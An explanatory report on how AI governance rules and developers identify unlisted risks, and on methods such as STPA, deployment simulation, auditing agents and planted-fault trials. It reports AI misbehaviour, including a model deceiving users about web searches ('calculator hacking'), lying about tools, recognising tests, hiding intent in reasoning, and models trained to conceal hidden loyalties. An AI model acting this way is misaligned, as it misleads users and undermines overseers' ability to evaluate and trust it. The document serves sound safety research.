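The strongest duty to look beyond a fixed list is in the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice. The Code covers large-scale risks, which it calls systemic. Signatories must always treat four risks as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Under Measure 2.1, as the Future of Life Institute summarises it, a signatory must also follow a structured process to draw up its own list of systemic risks. It must consider information from beyond the model, such as research on a type of risk, as well as how the model's capabilities, tendencies, tools and access could give rise to harm. Measure 2.2 then calls for scenarios for each risk the signatory identifies.

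This process would suit the pension-fund case well. The danger comes from many funds using the model and getting similar answers. A company would overlook this if it looked only at the model's highest abilities, but might think of it without a letter to prompt it if it asked what the model tends to do and who uses it. Once the company had identified the risk, it would have to write a scenario for it, even if it had no test for it.

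Under Measure 3.2 of the Code, evaluations should also include open-ended testing, "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". At least for behaviour, this is something no company had promised in 2025. But the stated purpose of the testing is to improve understanding of "the systemic risk", meaning one that the company has already identified. Suppose a tester is checking whether a model can help with cyberattacks and notices that copies of it have begun to leave each other coded messages. She has found an unexpected behaviour. For the company to treat this as a new risk, someone has to take it back to the list under Measure 2.1, and a company organised by subject may not have assigned anyone to do that.

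The Code's value also depends on how well each signatory searches for risks. A company could run the structured process, consult the usual sources and arrive at the same four risks. Signatories have to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, which can at least ask how they identified their risks, but the public sees much less.

### California's duty to disclose

SB 53 relies on public disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks, including risks from models it uses only internally. Each violation of that framework can bring a fine of up to $1 million, although Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. According to Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, disclose summaries of any assessments of catastrophic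 risk from internal use, and protect whistleblowers.

None of these duties requires a company to look for new kinds of risk. The statute also defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The harm must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. In that incident, the model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evaded its developer's or user's control. The definition would not cover a model that advised thousands of funds to sell the same bonds.

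The fines may discourage companies from promising to search. A company that promises four open-ended red-teaming exercises a year and holds three has violated its framework, but would not have if it had promised none. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments can create legal exposure but argue that accountability is the purpose of a framework. This is a fair reply to a company that wants credit for a promise without risking a penalty, but it gives a cautious lawyer no reason to add the promise, and California law leaves most of a framework's content up to the company.

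Lawmakers expected parts of SB 53 to go out of date, but *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that they provided no real way to update it beyond an annual report from a state agency. The group wants federal agencies to have the power to set and enforce standards. It prefers the approach of New York's RAISE Act, which, in the version the group described in late 2025, required companies to take reasonable precautions and avoid releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. A general duty of reasonable care could cover some dangers that no one had written down, but companies would learn only in court how much searching it required.

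Law and company policy have also shaped each other. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Companies now write new frameworks to satisfy those laws. If the first frameworks left out a type of danger, the laws and the next frameworks could leave it out too, even if every company complied fully.

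### What "foreseeable and material" leaves out

The definition of risk in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm", and the phrase "foreseeable and material" also appears in SB 53. In negligence cases, courts generally treat a harm as foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position could have anticipated it, whether or not the defendant did. On that reading, OpenAI could not defend itself by showing that nobody on its staff had thought about pension funds, if any competent economist would have. This puts some pressure on a company to think broadly.

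What a company can foresee depends on how hard it looks. A crash caused by identical advice might seem far-fetched to a team of biologists and security engineers until the economist writes to them, after which it is clearly foreseeable. A company that never invites economists will receive fewer such letters, and can honestly say that it could foresee fewer risks. A court might reject that defense, but usually only after the harm has happened.

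Some dangers remain outside the definition however widely a company consults. The hospital purchasing model that favours sellers using the same model is probably one. An expert could explain its behaviour afterwards, but a reasonable developer probably would not have anticipated it. The same goes for most behaviour that surprises a model's developers. They are likely to discover it only by testing or observing the model, and a duty limited to foreseeable risks does not clearly require them to do either.

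The word "material" may also exclude a model's contribution if it adds only slightly to a danger with many causes, even when the combined effect of a dozen companies' models is material. The reference to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses in a "single incident" could narrow the scope further. OpenAI gives this only as an example of what its definition includes, so a harm that builds up over a year is not automatically excluded. SB 53 makes the single incident part of the definition itself.

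The limit also affects what happens after release. OpenAI has to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable, along with the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that reasoning might fail. This record is useful for a planned change, such as giving the model new tools. But it will not include conditions that nobody could have predicted, so staff who check a deployed model against the record will not know to look for them.

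There is still a good argument for the limit, because nobody can assess a risk they cannot foresee, and companies should not be punished for bad luck. But a legislature could require companies to make a set effort to search. It could specify how many people from outside the company test a model, for how long and with what access, and require the company to record what they find. An inspector can check all of that even if the search turns up nothing. The closest rule now in force is the Code's requirement for open-ended testing.

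| Developer or law | Is there a duty to search? | Is there a named method? | Is there a route for adding a category? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, July 2026 | No, but it must publish its criteria for choosing which risks to assess | None for new types of harm; checks of logs and of model behaviour may reveal surprises | The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose, and the board approves; no fixed interval |
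| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework*, April 2026 | A general promise to keep assessing other risk domains | None | The company revises the framework "as appropriate", in practice at least once a year |
| Meta, framework of July 2025 | A promise to hold workshops, with no set frequency | Workshops with experts | New tests and possibly new risk domains, but only once a model can complete a threat scenario |
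| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | No explicit duty; the definition refers to "foreseeable and material" risks | None in the published summary | Senior staff propose and the legal department oversees; a full assessment at least every 12 months |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, beyond four fixed risks | A structured identification process and open-ended testing | Each signatory adds the systemic risks it identifies to its own list |
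| California's SB 53 | No | None | None for the statutory list, short of new legislation; a state agency reports annually |

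## How do experts search for hazards that nobody has listed?

Meta promises workshops and the EU's Code of Practice calls for a structured process, but experts looking for an unlisted hazard still need a starting point. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that AI companies' frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasting but describe no systematic method for identifying hazards. Experts can work more methodically by reasoning step by step about how a disaster might happen, exploring a model without a fixed target, or borrowing procedures that engineers developed for aircraft and chemical plants.

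### Threat modelling in two directions

Companies usually start with a catastrophe and work backwards. Version 1.1 of Meta's Frontier AI Framework (2025), for example, lists the automated takeover of a large company's well-defended network. Analysts identify the steps an attacker would have to take, such as getting in, finding valuable data, gaining wider access, and stealing the data or holding it to ransom. They then ask which abilities a model would need to do all this without human help. Meta's example is solving complex hacking puzzles as reliably as a professional. Meta tests for these abilities first and, if a model has all of them, tests whether it would make the attack possible.

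Meta starts from outcomes because they change more slowly than models do. A ransomed hospital network will be just as bad in five years, whatever software attacks it. Meta also treats each scenario as a necessary step toward the catastrophe, so if a model cannot enable the scenario, the company concludes that nobody can use the model to cause the outcome. This follows only if every path to the outcome includes that scenario. A model might be poor at hacking puzzles but very good at talking help-desk staff into resetting passwords. Tests based on the puzzles would suggest that the model could not enable an attack, even though an attacker could use it to get in with a reset password.

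Analysts working forwards start with a new model capability and ask what it could lead to. Meta says in the second version of its framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, that it also does this in advance for models with new capabilities. Suppose a model becomes able to hold thousands of natural phone conversations at once. A panel lists who might want that, and a former emergency call handler points out that her colleagues could not safely hang up on a caller who sounded frightened. The panel has now identified a new outcome, a city whose emergency lines are jammed, which it would not have found by starting from a network break-in. It can then work backwards from that outcome to see what else an attacker would need.

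Campos and colleagues describe how nuclear and aviation engineers routinely combine the two directions. They draw event trees, which trace an initial event forwards to its consequences, and fault trees, which trace a failure back to its possible causes.

In AI, the backward search tends to begin with past disasters. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), analysts typically start from the most severe outcomes, which they can draw from past attacks such as NotPetya, malware that spread worldwide in 2017. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a review from the University of Oxford and other institutions, warns that the record of AI incidents is a poor guide to what could happen. Many incident databases rely on voluntary reports, which may favour events that attracted publicity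 over those that were most likely or most severe.

The forward search has no natural end because a general-purpose model can do so many things. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) calls it intractable to list every possible harm, and instead gives assessors a structured catalogue of a system's characteristics and some example hazards, which they have to extend for the system they are assessing.

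Outsiders can't easily tell whether Meta's threat modelling has found anything new. The second version of its framework adds loss of control to cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but other developers had listed loss of control for years. Meta also withholds the detailed steps of its scenarios, partly for security, so outsiders can't see which ideas came from a workshop. Meta has at least loosened the trigger for an extra threat modelling exercise. A model now need only be likely to contribute substantially to a threat scenario, rather than carry out the whole scenario.

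### Open-ended red teaming

Unlike threat modelling, open-ended red teaming can begin only once a model exists, because the testers need something to attack. Campos and colleagues define it as red teaming that is not limited to predefined categories of risk. The testers look for anything that could make the model dangerous and that the earlier threat modelling missed. They need relevant expertise, enough time and adequate access to the model. Campos and colleagues want developers to use both their own staff and outside organisations, and to promise not to interfere with or suppress what the outsiders find.

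Searching for unlisted hazards is different from testing whether a safeguard holds against a known hazard. Suppose a company tells a red team to get a model to explain how to sabotage a town's water supply. The testers try hundreds of disguised requests, the model refuses them all, and the company records that the safeguard worked.

Suppose the company gives the same model to a former water plant manager, who has two weeks to explore it and no specific hazard to look for. She uploads ten years of council minutes and job advertisements and asks for a staffing plan. The answer identifies the nights when nobody qualified is on duty. Every document was public and the request was innocent, so the model had no reason to refuse. But by combining the documents, it has revealed something the town would not want a saboteur to know.

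Campos and colleagues recommend triaging a finding like this in several stages, each more thorough than the last. The company might first check whether the model does the same with records from other towns. It could then draw a fishbone diagram, with the event at the head and possible causes along the bones. These causes might include the length of the documents the model can read or the lack of a filter for combined information. If the finding still looked serious, analysts would write a threat model for it, and the company would revise its risk assessment and build a test for the next model.

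There is little evidence on how well this kind of search works. Campos and colleagues explain how to organise one and point to OpenAI's published account of testing GPT-4o as a good foundation, but they don't report what any such search has found or what it cost. The results also depend heavily on which experts the company invites. The manager, for example, noticed the gap in the rota because she had once had to fill such gaps.

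### Two methods from safety engineering

Engineers have used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) since the 1940s. Analysts list every function of a system and ask how each could fail, which is the useful step for finding unlisted hazards. They then score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiply the three scores to set priorities. The ranking needs care because failures with very different consequences can get the same result. A failure that scores 9, 2 and 8 gets 144, as does one that scores 4, 6 and 6, but the first might kill people and the second might be a nuisance.

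Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) examines a system one part at a time, so it can miss harm that arises when every part works as intended. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) chose not to use it for this reason in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) instead extends FMEA to AI agents by adding failures of planning and action. For groups of agents working together, it also adds communication failures and "emergent collective behavior". These categories are useful reminders of what to check, but an analyst who reaches "emergent collective behavior" still has to work out which behaviour to worry about.

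System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, looks for hazards in the way parts of a system interact. Analysts name the losses that the people affected would find unacceptable, then diagram who or what controls each process, including people, departments and software. For every instruction in the diagram, they ask whether harm could follow if it is not given, if it is given, if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or if it lasts too long or ends too soon. Finally, they work out how each unsafe instruction could come about.

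### A calendar agent with three tools

In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) apply a version of STPA to an AI agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. The agent has three tools, for reading events, changing events and sending email. Suppose its developers start by worrying that an outsider will hide malicious instructions in an invitation, that the agent will delete something important, and that it will move a meeting it shouldn't.

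The analysts first identify what the people affected could lose. The user values privacy, so one loss is the exposure of her private information. The colleagues she meets value prompt notice, so another is a late or missing update. The analysts then examine the agent's instruction to send an email. The table applies the four standard STPA questions to that instruction when the user books a medical appointment that clashes with a meeting with Bob.

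| Question about the email | What could happen | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| What if the agent doesn't send it? | Bob waits in an empty meeting room | Bob |
| What if the agent does send it? | The email tells Bob that the user has an appointment at a sexual health clinic | The user |
| What if it goes out at the wrong time or in the wrong order? | The agent tells Bob about the new time, then fails to change the calendar | Both |
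| What if the exchange goes on too long or stops too soon? | The agent keeps proposing new times after both have agreed on one | Both |

The leak in the second row was not on the developers' list. It can happen without an attacker and with all three tools working as designed. The agent reads the calendar to find the clash, and it writes to Bob because he should know about the change. Testing each tool separately would reveal nothing wrong, and improving only the notifications might make the leak more likely.

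Doshi and colleagues turned the finding into a rule that software can enforce: no email may contain details private to someone other than the recipient. They then built a formal model of the agent and had a program check every possible sequence of actions up to a set length. The program quickly found leaks in the model without such rules and found none after they were added. This shows that a rule works once written, but the analysts had already found the hazard by asking what the user would mind losing.

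The example was chosen to illustrate the method, so it is weak evidence of how often STPA finds something that a careful engineer would miss. Doshi and colleagues also chose an agent with one job. They argue that general-purpose agents are hard to secure because their scope is too wide for anyone to state precise safety requirements. Frontier developers have this problem, since the same model may be used both to manage calendars and to buy anaesthetics.

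### What the exercises found, and what they cost

In the clearest published test of both methods, *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) applied each method to the preparation of a text-to-image model's training data, to the finished product and to its use by artists. They found many known problems and some they had not seen reported before. For example, a filter meant to remove non-English text could also remove new English words, or words used mainly by particular social groups. The model might then be unable to draw what artists from those groups described.

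FMEA and STPA both revealed this problem. STPA also revealed hazards in how people work together, such as the ethics team sending its filtering requirements to the product team too late for anyone to build them in. Tests of the finished model would not trace a bad image back to that delay.

The lead researcher spent 10 to 12 hours on each of the six analyses, or 60 to 72 hours in total. The team had also worked with 15 artists across three workshops and interviewed eight people who build or evaluate such models. This is little work by the standards of frontier AI. But none of the researchers had ten years' experience in safety engineering, and they lacked a developer's inside knowledge, so they worked from interviews and public documents. They also had to assume which team controlled what, and they warn that different assumptions would have produced different hazards.

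Google tried STPA on the reliability of one of its services. Mylius reports that two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and that doing the analysis in advance would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That judgement was made in hindsight and concerns ordinary software, but if it is even roughly right, the analysis was well worth the engineers' time.

Carlucci and colleagues studied a case closer than the others to the risks that frontier frameworks cover. They applied STPA and two related methods to an imaginary AI company whose coding agent can change the company's own software. They found that a monitor could raise a correct alarm too late for anyone to act on it, and that safeguards could weaken gradually through ordinary work without any single failure. They also found that the published frameworks on which they based the company identify someone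 who can widen a model's deployment but nobody with matching authority to narrow it. Tests of the model alone would miss these problems. Because the imaginary company is based on public documents, real developers may have filled these gaps without saying so.

Software used for hazard analysis can introduce its own hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses an AI model to write safety analyses. The hazards included an unlogged request to the model and a report released while the tool's own checks still showed errors. A company that asks an AI system to list its hazards should therefore analyse that system too.

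### Can experts find what they cannot imagine?

One objection to all these methods is that they rely on people, who find only what they can imagine. Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026), in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, note that participants in risk workshops tend to anchor on familiar problems such as privacy and security. If none of the experts has thought of a danger, a more orderly procedure might only help them organize the dangers they already know.

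Structured prompts help because they make experts consider questions that would not otherwise occur to them. Experts found the problem of the late filtering requirements by asking STPA's standard question about timing, which few people would think to ask about an image generator. Chemical engineers use a similar technique called a hazard and operability study, in which they apply words such as "no", "more" and "less" to each feature of a process. For the model that advises pension funds, applying "more" to the number of funds that use it leads experts to ask what happens when ten thousand funds get the same advice in the same hour. That question brings them close to identifying the bond-market crash without having thought of it first, although someone must still treat the number of customers as a feature worth examining.

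Varied teams and unfamiliar starting material may also help. Zhou and colleagues built a tool in which AI agents play people affected by a product. Each agent suggests others who might be affected, such as a parent or a pharmacist, and the agents then discuss risks. The tool can prioritize risks raised by agents that link otherwise separate groups. Unlike the AI agents that developers now use to audit models, it is meant to prepare a human workshop, not replace one.

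The researchers tested the tool with 40 young chatbot users, mostly from non-Western backgrounds, in 11 teams. Five teams started from risks that AI practitioners had suggested, and six started from the same number of risks produced by the tool. All the teams then considered what might go wrong with a companion chatbot, what that would lead to, and what would follow from that.

| Average number of risks per team | Started from practitioners' risks | Started from the tool's risks |
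|---|---|---|
| Immediate consequences | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Second-order consequences | 5.2 | 8.7 |
| Third-order consequences | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| Total | 15.6 | 21.1 |

The teams that used the tool's list also named more social, economic and environmental harms (an average of 5.6, compared with 2.4), but slightly fewer risks to privacy and security. What people read at the start seems to affect which risks they think of later. An AI company that opens a workshop with the three or four categories already in its framework may therefore steer its guests back to them.

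The study by Zhou and colleagues was small, with eleven teams and one product, and a longer list of risks is not necessarily a better one. The researchers also had experts rate the tool's risks for novelty, and the tool scored higher than simpler uses of AI. But the ratings covered only risks that matched something the practitioners had already suggested, so the comparison left out any danger that no practitioner had thought of, the kind that a search for unknown risks is meant to find. One of the risks with the highest novelty score was that users might come to depend on the chatbot at the expense of real friendships, a harm that the researchers acknowledge earlier work had described.

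The objection is therefore partly right, because prompts and varied teams widen the search only within the description of the system that the experts start from. If the analysts leave a second agent off the diagram, STPA gives them no questions to ask about it. The search depends just as much on the list of losses. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) points out that engineers developed STPA for technologies such as aircraft, where people agree that outcomes like a crash are unsafe, and that there is less agreement about what is unsafe in AI.

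In the case of the hospital purchasing model, analysts who listed only the hospital and its patients might have overlooked the danger to independent suppliers. If they had also listed the suppliers, they could have asked what would happen if the model chose a seller for reasons unrelated to price or quality. They still could not have predicted that it would favour sellers running on the same model, but they would have had a reason to check its choices.

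Carlucci and colleagues accept that different analysts would probably list different hazards from the same documents. They regard this as normal for such methods, which record the analysts' judgements so that others can challenge them. A developer could also use the disagreement by having two teams analyse the same system separately. The overlap between their lists would give a rough estimate of how many hazards both had missed, as with the marked fish.

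### What remains unsettled

Ziosi and colleagues separate problems that need better practice from those that need better methods. They put the neglect of a model's surroundings in the first group. Company frameworks concentrate on what a model can do and tends to do, and are less systematic about the tools it has, how customers set it up and who uses it. The calendar agent's leak came from these surroundings. Methods for examining them already exist, so a company could start using them now.

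Other problems concern risk management itself. Ziosi and colleagues ask how anyone can systematically identify events with no precedent, or risks that arise from complex interactions. Fishbone diagrams, for example, suit a single event with separate causes but work badly for something like a race between competing companies, where each company's actions change what the others do. Catalogues of known AI risks reduce blind spots, but they can also make a search look complete when nobody has the data to show that it is. Ziosi and colleagues deliberately propose no solutions.

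They also ask how developers can foresee harms that appear only after other organisations have built the model into their own products. This is difficult partly because no single organisation can see the whole system. An AI developer cannot draw the control diagram for a hospital's purchasing department, because it doesn't know who approves the orders or how many suppliers there are. The hospital knows this but has little idea how the model behaves elsewhere. A useful STPA would need both organisations, but the developer usually has to decide whether to release the model before it knows the hospital will be a customer.

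## Can automated tests find unexpected behaviour before release?

Automated methods can cover far more ground than human red teamers, but so far they have proved better at measuring faults that somebody has already described than at finding new ones. One method, deployment simulation, has an unreleased model answer real past conversations in place of the model that answered them at the time. It relies on what current customers ask for because a developer does not know who its next customers will be. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's records to test models this way before their release. Other researchers have AI agents invent the test conversations, or use statistics to estimate what a set of tests has missed.

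### Replaying old conversations

Suppose a ChatGPT user asked GPT-5.2 for help with a rent dispute and, two replies later, asked it to look up the notice period in her city. The researchers delete everything after her request about the notice period and have GPT-5.4 write the next reply. They do the same with a large random sample of conversations, so the new model is tested on roughly the mix of requests it will receive after release.

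An automated audit then searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet on the researchers' list. The researchers add any that matter and write instructions for an AI grader, which checks the replies for each kind on the list. They use the share of replies flagged for each kind as their forecast of how often the released model will misbehave in that way. After the release, they run the same grader on real replies and compare the share it flags with the forecast.

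The study used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out business accounts, OpenAI's coding product Codex, conversations with attached files, and traffic from other companies' software. They listed 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and the other nine mostly concerned honesty, such as inventing facts or claiming to be working in the background.

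### How good were the forecasts?

The researchers registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered a revised set on 20 April, after the release. They first looked at how the model had behaved in use the day after that. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases (92%) where the real rate of a kind of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. OpenAI's standard tests, which reuse prompts that made earlier models misbehave, were right in 7 (54%). Only four of the 13 cases concern GPT-5.4. In three of their six misses, the standard tests found no extremist content from either model and so predicted no change. When Williams and colleagues included smaller changes, the simulation was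 right in 20 of 27 cases and the standard tests in 16. The simulation seems better, but its lead is less certain than the 92% and 54% figures suggest.

The forecasts of exact rates varied widely in accuracy. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the real rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 6.7. The table gives some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

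| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted that lying about tools would triple, which a developer would want to know before release. But it also predicted that the model would invent facts half as often as its predecessor, when it actually did so more often. Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 had. The simulation beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Nobody knows before release which categories will change that much.

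### Calculator hacking

The worst forecast in the table was for calculator hacking, the only new kind of misbehaviour the researchers found. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. A user who asked what a trip would cost might get a correct sum but wrongly believe that the model had looked up the prices. According to an earlier OpenAI post, which the forum user Jayjader quotes, the cause was a training bug that rewarded the model for superficial use of web tools, and calculator hacking made up most of GPT-5.1's deceptive behaviour in deployment.

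When the researchers had GPT-5.1 answer old GPT-5 conversations, the automated audit detected the behaviour. GPT-5.1 was already public, so the study shows only that the audit would have found the fault before release if it had been run then. GPT-5 had not shown this behaviour in the original conversations, so ordinary requests from old conversations were enough to reveal a fault that only the new model had.

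The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5.4 respond to conversations from its own deployment. Because these contained requests it had really received, any remaining gap had to come from the simulation itself. For the largest errors, including this one, most of the gap remained. The researchers suspect this was because they ran the model through different software from that used to serve ChatGPT users, a problem they say they have since fixed. They estimate that their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 with a perfectly realistic set-up.

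An error of this kind can also hide a fault completely. A sample of 200,000 simulated replies would contain three or four examples of calculator hacking at 1.7 cases per 100,000, compared with about 70 at the real rate. If the behaviour had been new in GPT-5.4, the audit might well have missed it.

### What flags a fault that has no name?

Each grader answers a written question, such as whether the reply misstated what a tool returned, so the graders cannot flag a fault that nobody has named yet. Only the audit is open-ended. It proposes new kinds of misbehaviour, and a separate review decides whether they fall outside the existing list.

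After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers audited about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kind of misalignment. They had assumed that the audit would catch any fault that appeared at least ten times. If so, it would almost certainly have caught a new fault as common as one reply in 35,000, because the sample should have contained about twenty examples. But they did not test this assumption by planting faults for the audit to find. The only evidence for it is calculator hacking, which Williams and colleagues describe as relatively common and as limited evidence of the audit's sensitivity.

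The audit also looked only for misconduct by the model, not for new kinds of harm that people might use it to cause. The graders judge one reply at a time, so they can miss harm that arises from many replies together, as when the pension funds each receive a sensible answer and all sell the same bonds. The study would not have covered the hospital's purchasing model, which would run inside another company's software. Even if it had covered that traffic, an order from a reputable supplier would have looked normal. To notice the pattern, an auditor would have to compare the suppliers the model chose across thousands of orders, and would need a reason to do so.

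The graders for misalignment also read the model's written reasoning, which often shows what GPT-5.1 and its successors are doing. OpenAI warns that future models may write reasoning that is harder to understand or learn to hide their intent, and this part of the method would then stop working.

### New uses and long tasks

Old conversations show what people asked of an older model, so if a developer adds live video, no record will contain a user filming her laboratory bench and asking what went wrong. Williams and colleagues caution that their results do not cover such jumps in what a model can do. Ordinary use also changes over time. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between successive models, so the researchers now think they should have replayed only the most recent conversations.

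Long tasks are harder to replay. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, each depending on the results of earlier ones. If the new model deletes a file that the old one kept, the record doesn't contain what would have happened next. Running the new model on live systems would show this, but could cause the harm the test is supposed to predict.

The researchers therefore used another AI model to simulate the tools. They took about 120,000 coding tasks that GPT-5.4 had done for OpenAI's staff and used them to forecast how GPT-5.5 would behave. The simulator had access to the original record, a copy of the code from that moment, past responses from similar tools, and read-only versions of online services. The researchers then showed a third model a real and a simulated ending to the same task and asked it to pick the real one. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time when the simulator had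 none of this extra material, and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

That is impressive, but the original record helps less when the new model takes a very different path from the old one, which is likely when its behaviour is unexpected. Each simulation also replays only one task. If copies of a model had begun leaving notes for one another in shared code, a simulation could show one copy writing a note, but not what the other copies did after reading it.

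Outsiders have no access to OpenAI's records, so the researchers also made forecasts from 100,000 conversations in WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 with OpenAI's records to 2.44 with WildChat, and the WildChat forecasts correctly identified the better-behaved of two models 64% of the time. An outside auditor could use such forecasts as a rough check on a company's claims.

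### Does the model know it is being tested?

A model that can recognise a test may behave better during the test than afterwards. Researchers call recognising a test "evaluation awareness". Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave a separate copy of the model the full record of a conversation or task and asked whether the conversation or task was a test. They also searched the model's reasoning for explicit statements that it was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", or reasoning about how someone might be overseeing it.

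| Measure | Real conversations | Simulated deployment | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the model judges it to be a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| The reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | Within 2.6 times the real rate | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | Within 2.6 times the real rate | 0.84–76% |

The copy usually recognised the other tests from their format, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to produce a particular file. When it mistook a real conversation for a test, the user was often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with homework. Replayed conversations avoid most of these clues because real people wrote the requests. One clue remains because another model wrote the earlier replies, and a future model might notice that they don't sound like its own.

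OpenAI acknowledges that evaluation awareness has influenced the results of alignment evaluations. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, examined early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. It gave strong evaluation awareness as one reason it could not properly assess the model's alignment, according to *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, a forum post about the model's system card (the safety report that comes with a release). Apollo later found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, as Forkast reports. The newer model may recognise fewer tests, or it may only comment on them less often.

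### AI agents as auditors

Old conversations contain few of the situations that worry safety researchers most, such as a model discovering fraud by its employer or learning that it is about to be replaced. Auditing agents create these situations. To use Petri, which Anthropic released as a free tool in October 2025, a person writes a short seed instruction, such as "see whether the model hides its own bookkeeping error". An auditor model turns the seed into a scenario, talks to the model under test over many turns, and changes tactics as the conversation develops. A judge model then scores the transcripts on qualities such as honesty and, as SiliconANGLE (2025) explains, flags the risky ones for people to read.

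Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) reports that in the first trial, on 14 models with 111 seeds, the agents drew out deception, attempts to undermine oversight, whistleblowing and help with human misuse. Researchers had worried about all of these for years, and a seed usually specifies which one the auditor should look for. Surprises are more likely in how a model misbehaves, or in which situation. For example, an auditor with the bookkeeping seed might discover that the model confesses to its manager but not to the tax office.

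Anthropic turned to these agents because there is far more behaviour to check than its researchers could test by hand. It has used Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, so Petri's results form part of the evidence in the company's 2026 system cards. Anthropic reports that the UK's AI Security Institute used a version before its public release. Evaluation awareness is also most troublesome in artificial scenarios. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make the scenarios more realistic, along with 70 new ones.

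### Trials with planted faults

To learn how much an auditing agent misses, researchers need models whose faults they already know. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models by training copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country, and was also trained not to confess. An AI investigator running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The investigator succeeded if any guess was right.

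Using only ordinary chat, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. Its best tool raised this to 58.0%. With this tool, a helper model wrote many varied openings, which the model under test continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. The same method without the helper brought no improvement, so the gain seems to have come from the variety of the prompts. Tools that inspect a model's internal workings did worse than the best prompting tools, and one meant to push the model towards honesty reduced success to 22.3%.

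Summaries of Petri's conversations also lowered the overall rate slightly, to 30.9%, but they changed which faults the investigator found. With the summaries, the investigator found a model's habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 attempts, up from 17. It found a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60 using ordinary chat. Sheshadri and colleagues attribute the drop to Petri's standard seeds, most of which give the model an opportunity for high-stakes sabotage. A developer would do better to run both kinds of search than to choose only the one with the higher average.

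Detection also depended on how the researchers had planted the fault. The best tool found it more than 80% of the time when they had trained the model on documents describing its behaviour, but the tool's advantage largely disappeared when they had trained the model on examples of the behaviour and then penalised it for confessing. Sometimes the investigator had the evidence but could not tell it from noise, or failed to draw the right conclusion from it.

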